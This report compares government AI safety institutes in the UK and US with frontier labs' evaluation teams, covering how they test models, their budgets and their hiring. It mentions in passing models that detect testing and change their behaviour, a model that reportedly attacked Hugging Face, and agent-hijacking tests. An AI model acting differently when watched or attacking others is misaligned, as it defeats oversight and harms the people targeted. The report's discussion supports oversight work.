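# Staffing, pay and compute: government AI safety institutes against frontier labs' evaluation teams

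## What are government AI safety institutes, and what would closing the gap with the labs mean?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to make them safer. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in late 2023. Singapore also had a national testing body by then, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one has changed its name twice, and this report uses its second name, CAISI.

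Both institutes test other organisations' products. A handful of companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models. Each lab has an evaluation team that measures what a model can do, especially dangerous things, and how well its safeguards hold. To tell ministers something the labs have not already told them, an institute has to do much of the same work on a public budget.

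### The steps of an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described its five-step method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post looking back on its first year.

Testers begin an evaluation by picking a way in which people could come to harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and tracing the path from something a model can do, such as writing a certain kind of code, to the damage. UK AISI calls this risk modelling. The team also tries to set a capability threshold, the result that would count as alarming, before it sees any scores. Some of the material is secret because it concerns who might want to mount such an attack and what stops them now, so the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reserved national-security evaluations for governments.

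The team then turns the path into tasks. Some are plain questions, while others give the model a computer and tools and let it act over many steps, as an agent. One popular format is "capture the flag", in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target system, so anyone can see whether it succeeded. Testers often use stand-ins because they do not want to elicit a real weapon. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on a harmless virus can give the same advice on a dangerous one. Domain experts have to check this assumption for each stand-in.

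Good tasks take a lot of expert time. DualChem, a chemistry test that the data company Scale AI built with CAISI and released in October 2026, has 600 questions that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need questions no model has seen, because models learn widely distributed tests. A task therefore loses value as it spreads and has to be replaced. Agent tasks also need engineers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that CAISI staff built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, to test whether an attacker could hijack an agent working inside it.

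The third step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. Testers reword the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning), break its safeguards, and wrap it in software that lets it use tools and try again. They tune and score the model on separate tasks to avoid overstating what it can do. Understating it worries people more, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the mistake doesn't show in the score. UK AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might.

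Testers then score the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open-ended answers reveal more. For these, experts write a marking guide, a second language model applies it, and testers check its marks against human ones. Partial credit lets testers see when a model is approaching a threshold. Because a raw score means little by itself, testers compare it with the scores of earlier models or of people, either experts or novices depending on the threat.

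Finally, someone has to judge the risk. UK AISI sorts its tests into tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Manual work and some expert red-teaming (deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses) take another one to two weeks. Full red-teaming takes several weeks and can include human uplift evaluations, which compare people using the model for a harmful task with people using existing tools such as internet search.

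The steps draw on different resources:

| Step | People | Compute | Access to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a threat | Domain experts, some with security clearance | Almost none | None |
| Building tasks | Domain experts and engineers, for long periods | Some, to try tasks on public models | None |
| Eliciting best performance | Skilled machine-learning researchers | The most, since every retry and longer run costs more | The deepest: safeguards off, fine-tuning |
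| Scoring | Experts to write marking guides and check marks | Some, for the marking model | None beyond the model's answers |
| Judging the risk | Experts, red-teamers, volunteers for uplift studies | Little | Repeated, for follow-up tests |

An institute can therefore do a lot before a lab hands over a model. UK AISI tries to have its tasks, its methods and even a draft of the report ready by then. After that, UK AISI depends on the lab. It asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also asks to talk regularly with the lab's own testers and to see their internal results.

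### What the labs' evaluation teams do

The labs' teams go through much the same steps, but the company itself decides how to act on the results. OpenAI's Preparedness staff test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and the company's Preparedness Framework ties the results to risk levels that determine which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for similar abilities, and its findings inform the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about safeguards for stronger models. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have tested its Gemini models for abilities including hacking, deception and copying themselves. The labs seldom publish how many people do this work or what it costs, so any comparison with an institute is partly an estimate.

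In 2023 the labs had most of the expertise, mostly for practical reasons. They had the models first and could test them during training as well as at the end. The engineers who had trained a model, and so knew best how to get the most out of it, worked for the same employer as the testers. The labs also had the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which let researchers look inside a model for dangers that conversation with it may not show. In January 2025 TIME described that science as still young and practised mostly in private at the companies. When the UK government founded its institute, it conceded that most evaluations of advanced systems took place inside the top companies and that no outsider could verify the results.

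### How the institutes began, and what they may do

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced in April 2023. A month later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street, where, according to TIME, Sunak got each of them to agree to pre-deployment access, which lets the government test a model before its public release. Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* dates the launch to 2 November. The body was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute, and was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

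The founding paper gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The paper also states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not label any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions.

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* attributed the change to a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The wording matches an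 executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described NASA officials hurrying to carry out the order.

CAISI's mandate, as described on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is narrower on safety than the British institute's but wider on geopolitics. It covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security (above all cyber, biological and chemical), and assessments of rival countries' models. In March 2026 NIST reported agreements with three frontier labs. These give CAISI access to models before and after release, let the parties exchange results confidentially, and waive the labs' terms of service so that testers may jailbreak the models (trick them into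 bypassing their safeguards). CAISI also chairs the TRAINS taskforce, which lets it call on specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and other parts of government.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added classified benchmarks under the NSA and a review before release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Another firm's note, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), puts the government's period of access at up to 30 days. The scheme is voluntary. The White House finalised its details in August but had not published them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

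Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can approve or ban a model. They can report a danger to the lab and to their own governments, but others decide whether to act on it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles, publish the data and prescribe national standards.

### Four parts of the gap

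"The gap" between the institutes and the labs is a loose phrase, and it covers four things that people can measure separately.

One part of the gap is skilled staff, meaning how many people can build hard tasks and elicit a model's best performance, and how good they are at it. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from the labs. Headcount is easy to find, but skill is harder to compare. Pay serves as a rough proxy for skill because it affects who applies.

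Another gap is in money and compute. The Associated Press estimates that UK AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, but it is more useful to compare the institutes' budgets with what a lab can spend on testing a single model.

More money would not give the institutes more information about the labs' models. In 2023 the British government asked the labs for their weights, but they refused and it dropped the request. The two sides settled on testing over the labs' own servers, with a promise that the labs would keep no logs and the testers would enter no classified material. The useful measures of access are which versions of a model an institute gets, how many days before release it gets them, and whether the lab shares its internal results.

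The fourth is continuity of staff. Testers learn by working on successive models, and much of what they learn about elicitation never gets written down. An institute can hire well and still fall behind if its people leave every year or if a new government changes its purpose, as happened in Washington in 2025.

### Does an inspector have to match the builder?

How large a gap matters depends on what the institutes are for, and people disagree about that.

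One view is that an inspector must be about as capable as the builder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) provides the premise that oversight assumes overseers can evaluate for themselves what they oversee, and weakens as the thing they oversee outgrows them. Irving gave TIME a practical reason for the same view. He said that ruling out a danger takes far more resources than finding one, and that some of the necessary experiments could only happen at the labs, given the access the institute had at the time.

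On the other view, an inspector needs only enough skill to check the builder's claims. For example, a company that wants to sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the device is safe and effective, and the agency's reviewers examine that evidence without having to build the device. Rost himself rates accountability under that regime as strong, and the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025. UK AISI's account of its role leans towards this view. It puts verifying companies' claims first among the benefits of outside testing and says that independent evaluations complement the developers' own.

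How close an institute must come to matching a lab depends on the claim it is checking. If a lab says its safeguards stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, one successful jailbreak refutes that, and a small, clever team may find it. It is harder to check a claim that the model could not help with the attack even if it tried, because the institute has to be able to draw out whatever capability the model has. A weak team will fail to do so and will agree with the lab even when the lab is wrong. To check that kind of claim, an institute has to come close to the lab's skill, compute and access, at least in the field concerned.

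Legal power also matters. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device or order a recall, so companies bring it the evidence. UK AISI and CAISI see only what the labs choose to show them and must produce any other evidence themselves. The analogy with medicine is also limited because most authorised devices are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess, and none of them uses generative AI.

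Rost also raises a problem for the matching view. Recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and he judges that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. If he is right, the labs have the same problem, and an institute that matched them would still not know enough. However, his paper consists of his own ratings of six cases, which he offers as hypotheses.

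The most defensible position lies between the two views. An institute needs elicitation about as good as a lab's for the few dangers it takes responsibility for, but it does not have to match the lab in other areas. Four tests would show whether it meets that standard.

To check a lab's claim, an institute must at least be able to reproduce the lab's findings, which requires the lab to disclose enough about its method for someone else to repeat it.

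One measure of the gap is whether an institute can find problems the lab missed. An institute that only ever confirms the lab's results adds independence, which has some value, but it gives a government no warning that the company could not have given. Secret knowledge about threats may make up for a smaller team in finding such problems.

An institute may not have time to finish testing a model before its release. UK AISI estimates that the first two tiers of testing take two to four weeks if they run one after the other, and that the deepest tier takes several weeks more. The American scheme offers at most 30 days. An institute that finds a danger in the sixth week can still tell the lab, but the public may already have the model.

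The fourth test is whether an institute can keep the people who can do this work. An institute that passes the other three tests on one model may fail them on the next if its testers have left to work for a lab.

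## How much money do the UK and US institutes have?

UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, and CAISI's is about $10 million. Most other figures in circulation are totals for several years, requests that Congress has not granted, or promises with no stated period. Comparing a four-year British total with a one-year American sum gives a ratio of more than thirty to one, while the yearly ratio is about nine to one.

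### What the UK has promised

British funding began in 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government promised the original taskforce £100 million. This was start-up money, and working out a yearly budget from it would require knowing how long it lasted.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now puts its funding at £66 million per financial year (April to March). It also mentions unspecified "long-term resourcing commitments" and more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. It is unclear whether the grants come out of the £66 million. If they do, and AISI pays them all in one year, it has about £51 million left for its own staff and testing. Research grants usually run for more than a year, so the real figure is probably higher. AISI lists priority access to the government's supercomputers separately, which suggests that the £66 million doesn't include it.

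The £240 million dates from the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists it among the pledges made by Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, and a note from another law firm, Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, places it within a larger AI package. According to Highways Magazine, that package covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the £240 million covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year. Over three years it would be £80 million a year.

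UK AISI's own figure of £66 million falls between those two results, so it is most likely the yearly rate of the £240 million settlement. An opinion column in Mint gives both figures in one sentence, and readers could easily mistake them for separate funding and add them together.

The newest money came in the Budget of October 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million for UK AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years this sum covers, although the same announcement gives £23 million "over the next three years" to a new AI Economics Institute and £10 million per year to work on jobs. UK AISI's current budget is about £66 million a year. If the new money starts in April 2027 and lasts until March 2030, when the current AI package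 ends, it adds £40 million a year and brings the total to about £106 million. If it has to last five years, the total is about £90 million a year. The budget would nearly triple only if the whole £120 million were spent in a single year.

UK AISI gets less than a third of the new British spending on AI security, which the industry body techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts at more than £415 million. A new AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100 million, and a centre for finding weaknesses in the country's computer systems gets £70 million. A National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, gets £40 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). These bodies may take over some of UK AISI's work, but they will also try to recruit some of the same specialists.

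The £360 million that the New York Times gave in May 2026 is the hardest figure to explain. It is more than five times the yearly budget that UK AISI reports, so it cannot be a yearly budget and does not belong in a comparison of them. The Spending Review's £240 million and the Budget's £120 million add up to exactly £360 million, but the government announced the £120 million five months after the newspaper printed its figure. The newspaper's number could instead be a rough total of everything promised since 2023, since the taskforce's £100 million and the Spending Review's £240 million add up to £340 million, but that is a guess.

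### What Congress has given CAISI

Congress gives NIST a lump sum for its research each year, and the appropriators (the committees that write the spending bills) attach a statement on how they want the agency to divide it. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the appropriators asked for "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

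The $55 million is a minimum for all of NIST's AI work, of which CAISI can receive at most $10 million, or 18%. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* also describes the deal as $55 million "including up to $10 million" for the centre. Some reports have wrongly credited CAISI with the whole $55 million, which makes its budget look more than half the size of UK AISI's when it is about a ninth.

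CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two fiscal years before that, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gives a consistent total of $30 million since the centre's founding. According to the brief, CAISI has no regular annual appropriation. Its budget stayed flat even though the administration had asked for 18.2% less than in fiscal 2025 for all the departments and agencies in that spending bill combined, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a cut that Congress largely rejected.

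Some sources put CAISI's funding at $15 million because they include part of a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects, lent CAISI $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reaches $15 million by adding half of the loan to the $10 million appropriation for 2026. According to its footnotes, the fund awarded the loan before CAISI took its present form and for a narrower purpose, mainly evaluating models and finding best practices for managing their risks. The loan period ended with fiscal 2026 on 30 September 2026, so unless something replaces the loan, the $10 million appropriation is the better guide to CAISI's current funding.

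The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress breaks this down into an $11 million base and $16 million of new money for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad. It says officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability led the White House to rush to set up a task force.

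Congress had not settled NIST's 2027 funding by mid-November. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). It would give NIST around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The committee's Democrats count $725 million of that for research and measurement, excluding local projects requested by individual members. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for CAISI. On 12 November 2026, six weeks into the new fiscal year, the Senate's text was still a draft awaiting a committee vote, according to a note on the committee's *Making appropriations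 for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026).

The extra $16 million would be about 2% of the House's research figure, so NIST could probably afford it. But under the House bill, CAISI would be asking for more money while NIST, its parent agency, was deciding what to cut.

Some members of Congress also want to write CAISI into law. At present an administration can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year, less than the White House requested, and appropriators would still have to supply the money each year.

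Obernolte thinks the figure is too low. During the committee's debate he proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. A month later, the week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources for recruitment, saying that people who can test these models would easily earn more in the private sector.

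### What would a fully equipped CAISI cost?

In 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the jobs that the administration has given CAISI, sorting them into four groups and working out the staff each would need. Developing evaluations and standards would cost the most, at $24.6 million. Monitoring the field and running the evaluations would cost $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry and foreign standards bodies $10.2 million, and bringing AI experts into government $3.5 million. Support staff, overheads, contractors and compute bring the total to as much as $84 million a year for what the think tank calls an "equipped" centre. A "limited" one, able to run basic evaluations and set basic standards, would cost $26 million.

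The whole estimate depends on the cost per employee. The think tank starts with a salary of $195,200, the maximum on the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a factor taken from NIST's own accounts, to cover the other costs of employing someone at an agency, which gives about $350,000. It adds 10% for other overheads, then adds 10% of that subtotal for contractors and grants and 8% of it for compute.

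The headcount follows from these numbers. Each employee brings a total cost of

$350,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ $454,000

so $84 million pays for about 185 people and $26 million for about 57 (arithmetic, as are the other results below). The compute line, at 8% of the subtotal, is about $5.7 million in the equipped version and $1.8 million in the limited one. In both cases that is roughly $31,000 of compute per employee per year.

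The think tank's itemised figures add up to a slightly smaller centre than its headline of "up to $84M". The four groups of work come to $52 million, enough for about 149 people at $350,000 each. The think tank assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which adds 15 to 25 more. That makes 164 to 174 people and a total of $74 million to $79 million.

The formula gives a good estimate of staffing at CAISI, the existing centre. A budget of $10 million should support about 22 people, and $15 million about 33. Mahmood reported in March 2026 that CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees. The same formula would give it a compute budget of $0.7 million to $1 million a year, though CAISI may divide its money differently.

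The Institute for Progress's assumption that CAISI can hire engineers to build its tests and then move them to other work seems doubtful. It says the tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", but tests lose their value as they spread and can become too easy as models improve. If CAISI has to keep replacing its tasks, its largest cost will not shrink after the first ones are built.

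The pay assumption is also too simple, as the think tank admits. Using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. According to Mahmood, an employee on the standard scale can receive at most $250,600, including bonuses. If half of the 185 people cost that much, the total rises to about $96 million.

Compute is the least certain part of the think tank's cost model. The think tank allots compute only 8% of the subtotal and doesn't explain why, though it notes that elicitation takes repeated experiments. If compute had to be 30% of the subtotal, the equipped centre would cost about $100 million, or CAISI would have to employ about 156 people instead of 185 to stay within $84 million. The right share depends on how many models CAISI tests and how long it lets each one run.

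The Institute for Progress's total is lower because it expects other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, to help build the chemical, biological and nuclear tests and to pay for some of that work from their own budgets. CAISI would therefore spend less than the government as a whole.

Other estimates are similar. Mahmood asks for $50 million to $100 million a year and Obernolte for close to $100 million. All of these estimates come from people arguing for a bigger CAISI, and this report has no published estimate from a sceptic to compare them with. But the existing budget pays for so few people that even the limited version would more than double the staff.

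The Institute for Progress argues that the Commerce Department could find much of the money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which it considers roughly 70% flexible, so an $84 million centre would take about 11% of the flexible part. But under the 2026 spending deal, a large transfer would probably need the appropriators' consent. MeriTalk reports that agencies may not cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5% without approval from Congress, and the appropriators set CAISI's own share at "up to" $10 million.

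The department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could pay CAISI to run evaluations for them. Such money might get the centre through a bad year, but it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. A bill called the EPIC Act would let companies and charities support NIST's work through a foundation. That would create a conflict of interest if the donors build the models that CAISI tests. The Institute for Progress sees the foundation as an addition to public funding for the core work.

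### The two budgets in one currency

The table converts the British sums at about $1.34 to the pound. That rate is based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026), which gave the extra £120 million as $161 million.

| Funding | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's stated budget, £66m | One year | $89m | $89m |
| 2025 Spending Review, £240m | Probably four years | $322m | About $80m |
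| October 2026 Budget, extra £120m | Not stated | $161m | $54m if spread over three years |
| CAISI appropriation, fiscal 2026 | One year | $10m | $10m |
| CAISI with half of the loan, fiscal 2026 | One year | $15m | $15m |
| H.R. 9363, not yet law | Yearly | – | $20m |
| White House request, fiscal 2027 | One year | $27m | $27m |
| Institute for Progress, limited centre | Yearly | – | $26m |
| Institute for Progress, equipped centre | Yearly | – | $84m |

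UK AISI's budget is almost nine times CAISI's appropriation, or about six times if the loan is counted as CAISI funding. The Associated Press ratio of about eight to one implies $80 million for the UK, which matches £240 million over four years. The nine-to-one and eight-to-one ratios therefore probably differ only because they use different British figures. Mahmood's "over $330 million" for the UK also looks like the Spending Review pledge at a slightly different exchange rate, and he clearly labels it as a total.

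The funding gap between the two institutes will not close soon, even if Congress grants everything the White House asked for. CAISI would then have $27 million. UK AISI would have $89 million without its new money and perhaps $142 million with it, between three and five times as much. The equipped centre in the think tank's model would give CAISI roughly the budget UK AISI already has, but the US government has shown no sign of funding it.

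Converting the budgets at the exchange rate gives only a rough comparison. Technical salaries are generally lower in the UK than in the US, so the same sum hires more testers in the UK. The figures also exclude the specialists CAISI borrows from other agencies and the supercomputers UK AISI uses. Neither government publishes its total spending on testing frontier models.

The difference is wider as a share of government spending. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year and the British public sector roughly £1.3 trillion, so UK AISI receives about £51 of every million pounds spent and CAISI about $1.40 of every million dollars, a ratio of about 35 to one.

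The Institute for Progress goes further and says the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share. That looks too high, because it implies that the US government spends nearly ten times as much as the British one. On the round figures above, it spends about four times as much, which makes the American equivalent of UK AISI's budget about $355 million. The think tank may have used a narrower British total, such as departmental budgets, which leave out most welfare payments and debt interest. The British total above includes local councils, while the American one leaves out states and cities. Adding those would raise the equivalent above $355 million, though not to $850 million.

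### What the labs spend

The comparison has few figures for the labs, and a figure for "safety" would not settle it, because a company can count anything from content moderation to basic research as safety. The Institute for Progress spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations before it set its staffing levels. It names UK AISI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as peers for comparison, but no lab.

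The best-known promise of compute from a lab is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that much, and by then OpenAI had disbanded it. Nobody outside the company could check the pledge because OpenAI did not publish the total it had secured. The team's research on controlling future systems also overlapped only partly with testing current ones.

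More recently, according to the British Budget, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the government's £120 million for UK AISI, but the credits only give free use of the models up to a stated price, and they cost the companies less than that price to provide. The lab will use the models to detect and track biological threats, so the credits do not measure what either company spends on checking its own products.

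Mahmood cites median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. At that rate, a lab team of 25 people, about the size of CAISI, would cost more than $12.5 million a year in pay alone, which is more than CAISI's whole appropriation. A team of 100, about the size of UK AISI's technical staff, would cost more than $50 million. These are rough estimates for hypothetical teams, and a lab may pay its evaluation staff more or less than its median engineer.

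Even if a lab published its evaluation budget, the figure would understate what the lab can bring to a test, because it need not include the hardware the lab already has or the help of the engineers who trained the model. An institute has to pay for its own experts, and it either pays for compute or relies on the lab to provide it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

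## How did the UK institute recruit researchers from the labs, and did they stay?

UK AISI grew from one frontier AI researcher to more than 100 technical staff in about three years. Its two best-known recruits from the labs, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, helped run its research, and both gave up their full-time posts in 2026. Neither announced a return to a lab. There is little record of whether the other researchers stayed, because neither the institute nor its department seems to have published how many leave each year or where they go.

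### From one researcher to more than 100

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became UK AISI, the technology department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join the civil service. Ministers later told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 researchers, according to an undated answer on the website Parallel Parliament.

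In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth announced that the research team's capacity had tripled. He seems to have measured capacity in years of experience, which rose from just over 50 to 150 within a few weeks. A few senior hires can raise that total a lot, so the tripling does not mean the team had three times as many people.

It is unclear how many researchers the institute had in February 2024. AISI's *Third progress report* mentions 23 new researchers since October, while techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* gives 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. The institute had 37 researchers if the 23 were in addition to the earlier 14, or 23 if that was the total. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, gives more than 30, which fits the lower total better, since an institute with 37 researchers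 in February would probably have reported a higher number by May.

After that, the institute's website doesn't reliably date its staff numbers. A page that listed posts from February 2026 still advertised "over 30 technical staff". By June 2026 AISI's *About* page gave the figure as more than 100, and AISI repeated it in October, adding that it was "scaling quickly".

These numbers cover technical staff only. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, counted roughly 100 employees in total. AISI lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from the technical staff, so the two figures conflict unless those teams are tiny. Perhaps the newspaper mistook the technical figure for the total, or the institute may count people on secondment and consulting contracts as staff where the newspaper did not. The institute knows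 its own payroll better, so the total is probably well above 100, though how far above is unclear. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, doesn't settle this because it gave a combined figure of roughly 200 officials for the institute and the department's AI Policy Directorate.

| Date | Technical staff | All staff | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
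| Second half of 2023 | 14 | – | Parallel Parliament |
| February 2024 | 23, or 23 new ones | – | techUK, AISI |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | – | AISI |
| May 2026 | – | Roughly 100 | The New York Times |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | – | AISI |
| October 2026 | Over 100 | – | AISI |

Between May 2024 and June 2026 the technical staff grew by about 70, or nearly three people a month net of departures. At a steady pace the institute would have had about 50 technical staff in December 2024, the bottom of its target range, but there is no evidence that the pace was steady.

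The institute could afford a larger staff at its current pay rates, but finding people who have the skills and will accept those rates is harder. Staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times. If 100 technical staff all earned that much, their pay would total £14.5 million before pensions and other employment costs, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget.

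### How a start-up inside a ministry hires

Hogarth wrote in 2023 that persuading leading AI researchers to join the government was the hardest part of building the taskforce. He put this down to the labs' pay, their prestige and how much people learn there. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote, in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted.

UK AISI describes itself as a start-up within government, and its hiring is closer to a technology company's than to a ministry's. According to AISI's *Careers*, as of November 2026, an applicant for a technical post sends a CV and a short statement, does one or two skills assessments such as a take-home coding test, and then has two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership. Other posts follow civil service requirements, but even for these the institute does not insist on the rigid situation, task, action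 and result format. It offers technical recruits the freedom to publish, research without pressure to ship a product, and early access to several labs' models, which a single lab can't offer because it sees only its own unreleased models.

Senior recruits could to some extent shape their own roles. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalled that before accepting the job, he asked what he would do there if other people were already covering evaluations. Someone asked him what he thought, so he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard and decided there was plenty of work.

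The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Visa sponsorship does not include security clearance. AISI says that not every role needs vetting, and that the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years.

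This limits what the institute gains by hiring abroad. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can start testing models without a clearance in some roles, but would usually have to wait two years for even the lowest level of vetting. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that experts without a long history in the UK may be unable to share what they know in classified settings. People who have just left an American lab are therefore the least likely to see the secret threat information that sets government testers apart. GovInsider also mentions rigid promotion structures as a source of frustration.

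To get round the problem, the government announced in May 2024 that the institute would open a San Francisco office that summer, with a first technical team under a research director. *Government's trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors in San Francisco*, a release carried by the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, Dstl, presented the office as a way to use the Bay Area's talent. It is unclear how far the plan got. In November 2026 the workplaces offered to applicants were London and six other British towns and cities.

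Exchanges with allied institutes are a smaller source of staff, and they move people between governments rather than bringing them in from the labs. Britain and the United States agreed in 2025 to exchange talent between their institutes, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from May 2026, allows for staff exchanges with Australia's institute. No staffing figures have followed from either agreement.

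In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to keep empowering it to recruit, Research Professional News reported. On 23 November 2026 the institute had no open technical vacancies, although the October Budget had allocated it £120 million in new money. It may have been between hiring rounds, and the money may not arrive until April 2027.

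### Who joined, and what they said about it

Irving was the institute's most senior recruit from a lab. He had led the Reflection team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment team at Google DeepMind. He agreed in December 2023 to join as a research director, started in April 2024, and later became chief scientist. Leung, who became chief technology officer in May 2024, had led OpenAI's governance team, and her background was more in policy than in building models.

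Two other research directors, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, were Oxford professors. Gal described the institute as the centre of the action, a place to have "true impact". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the red team, studied at Harvard and then turned down the usual technology job in San Francisco to join the institute. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

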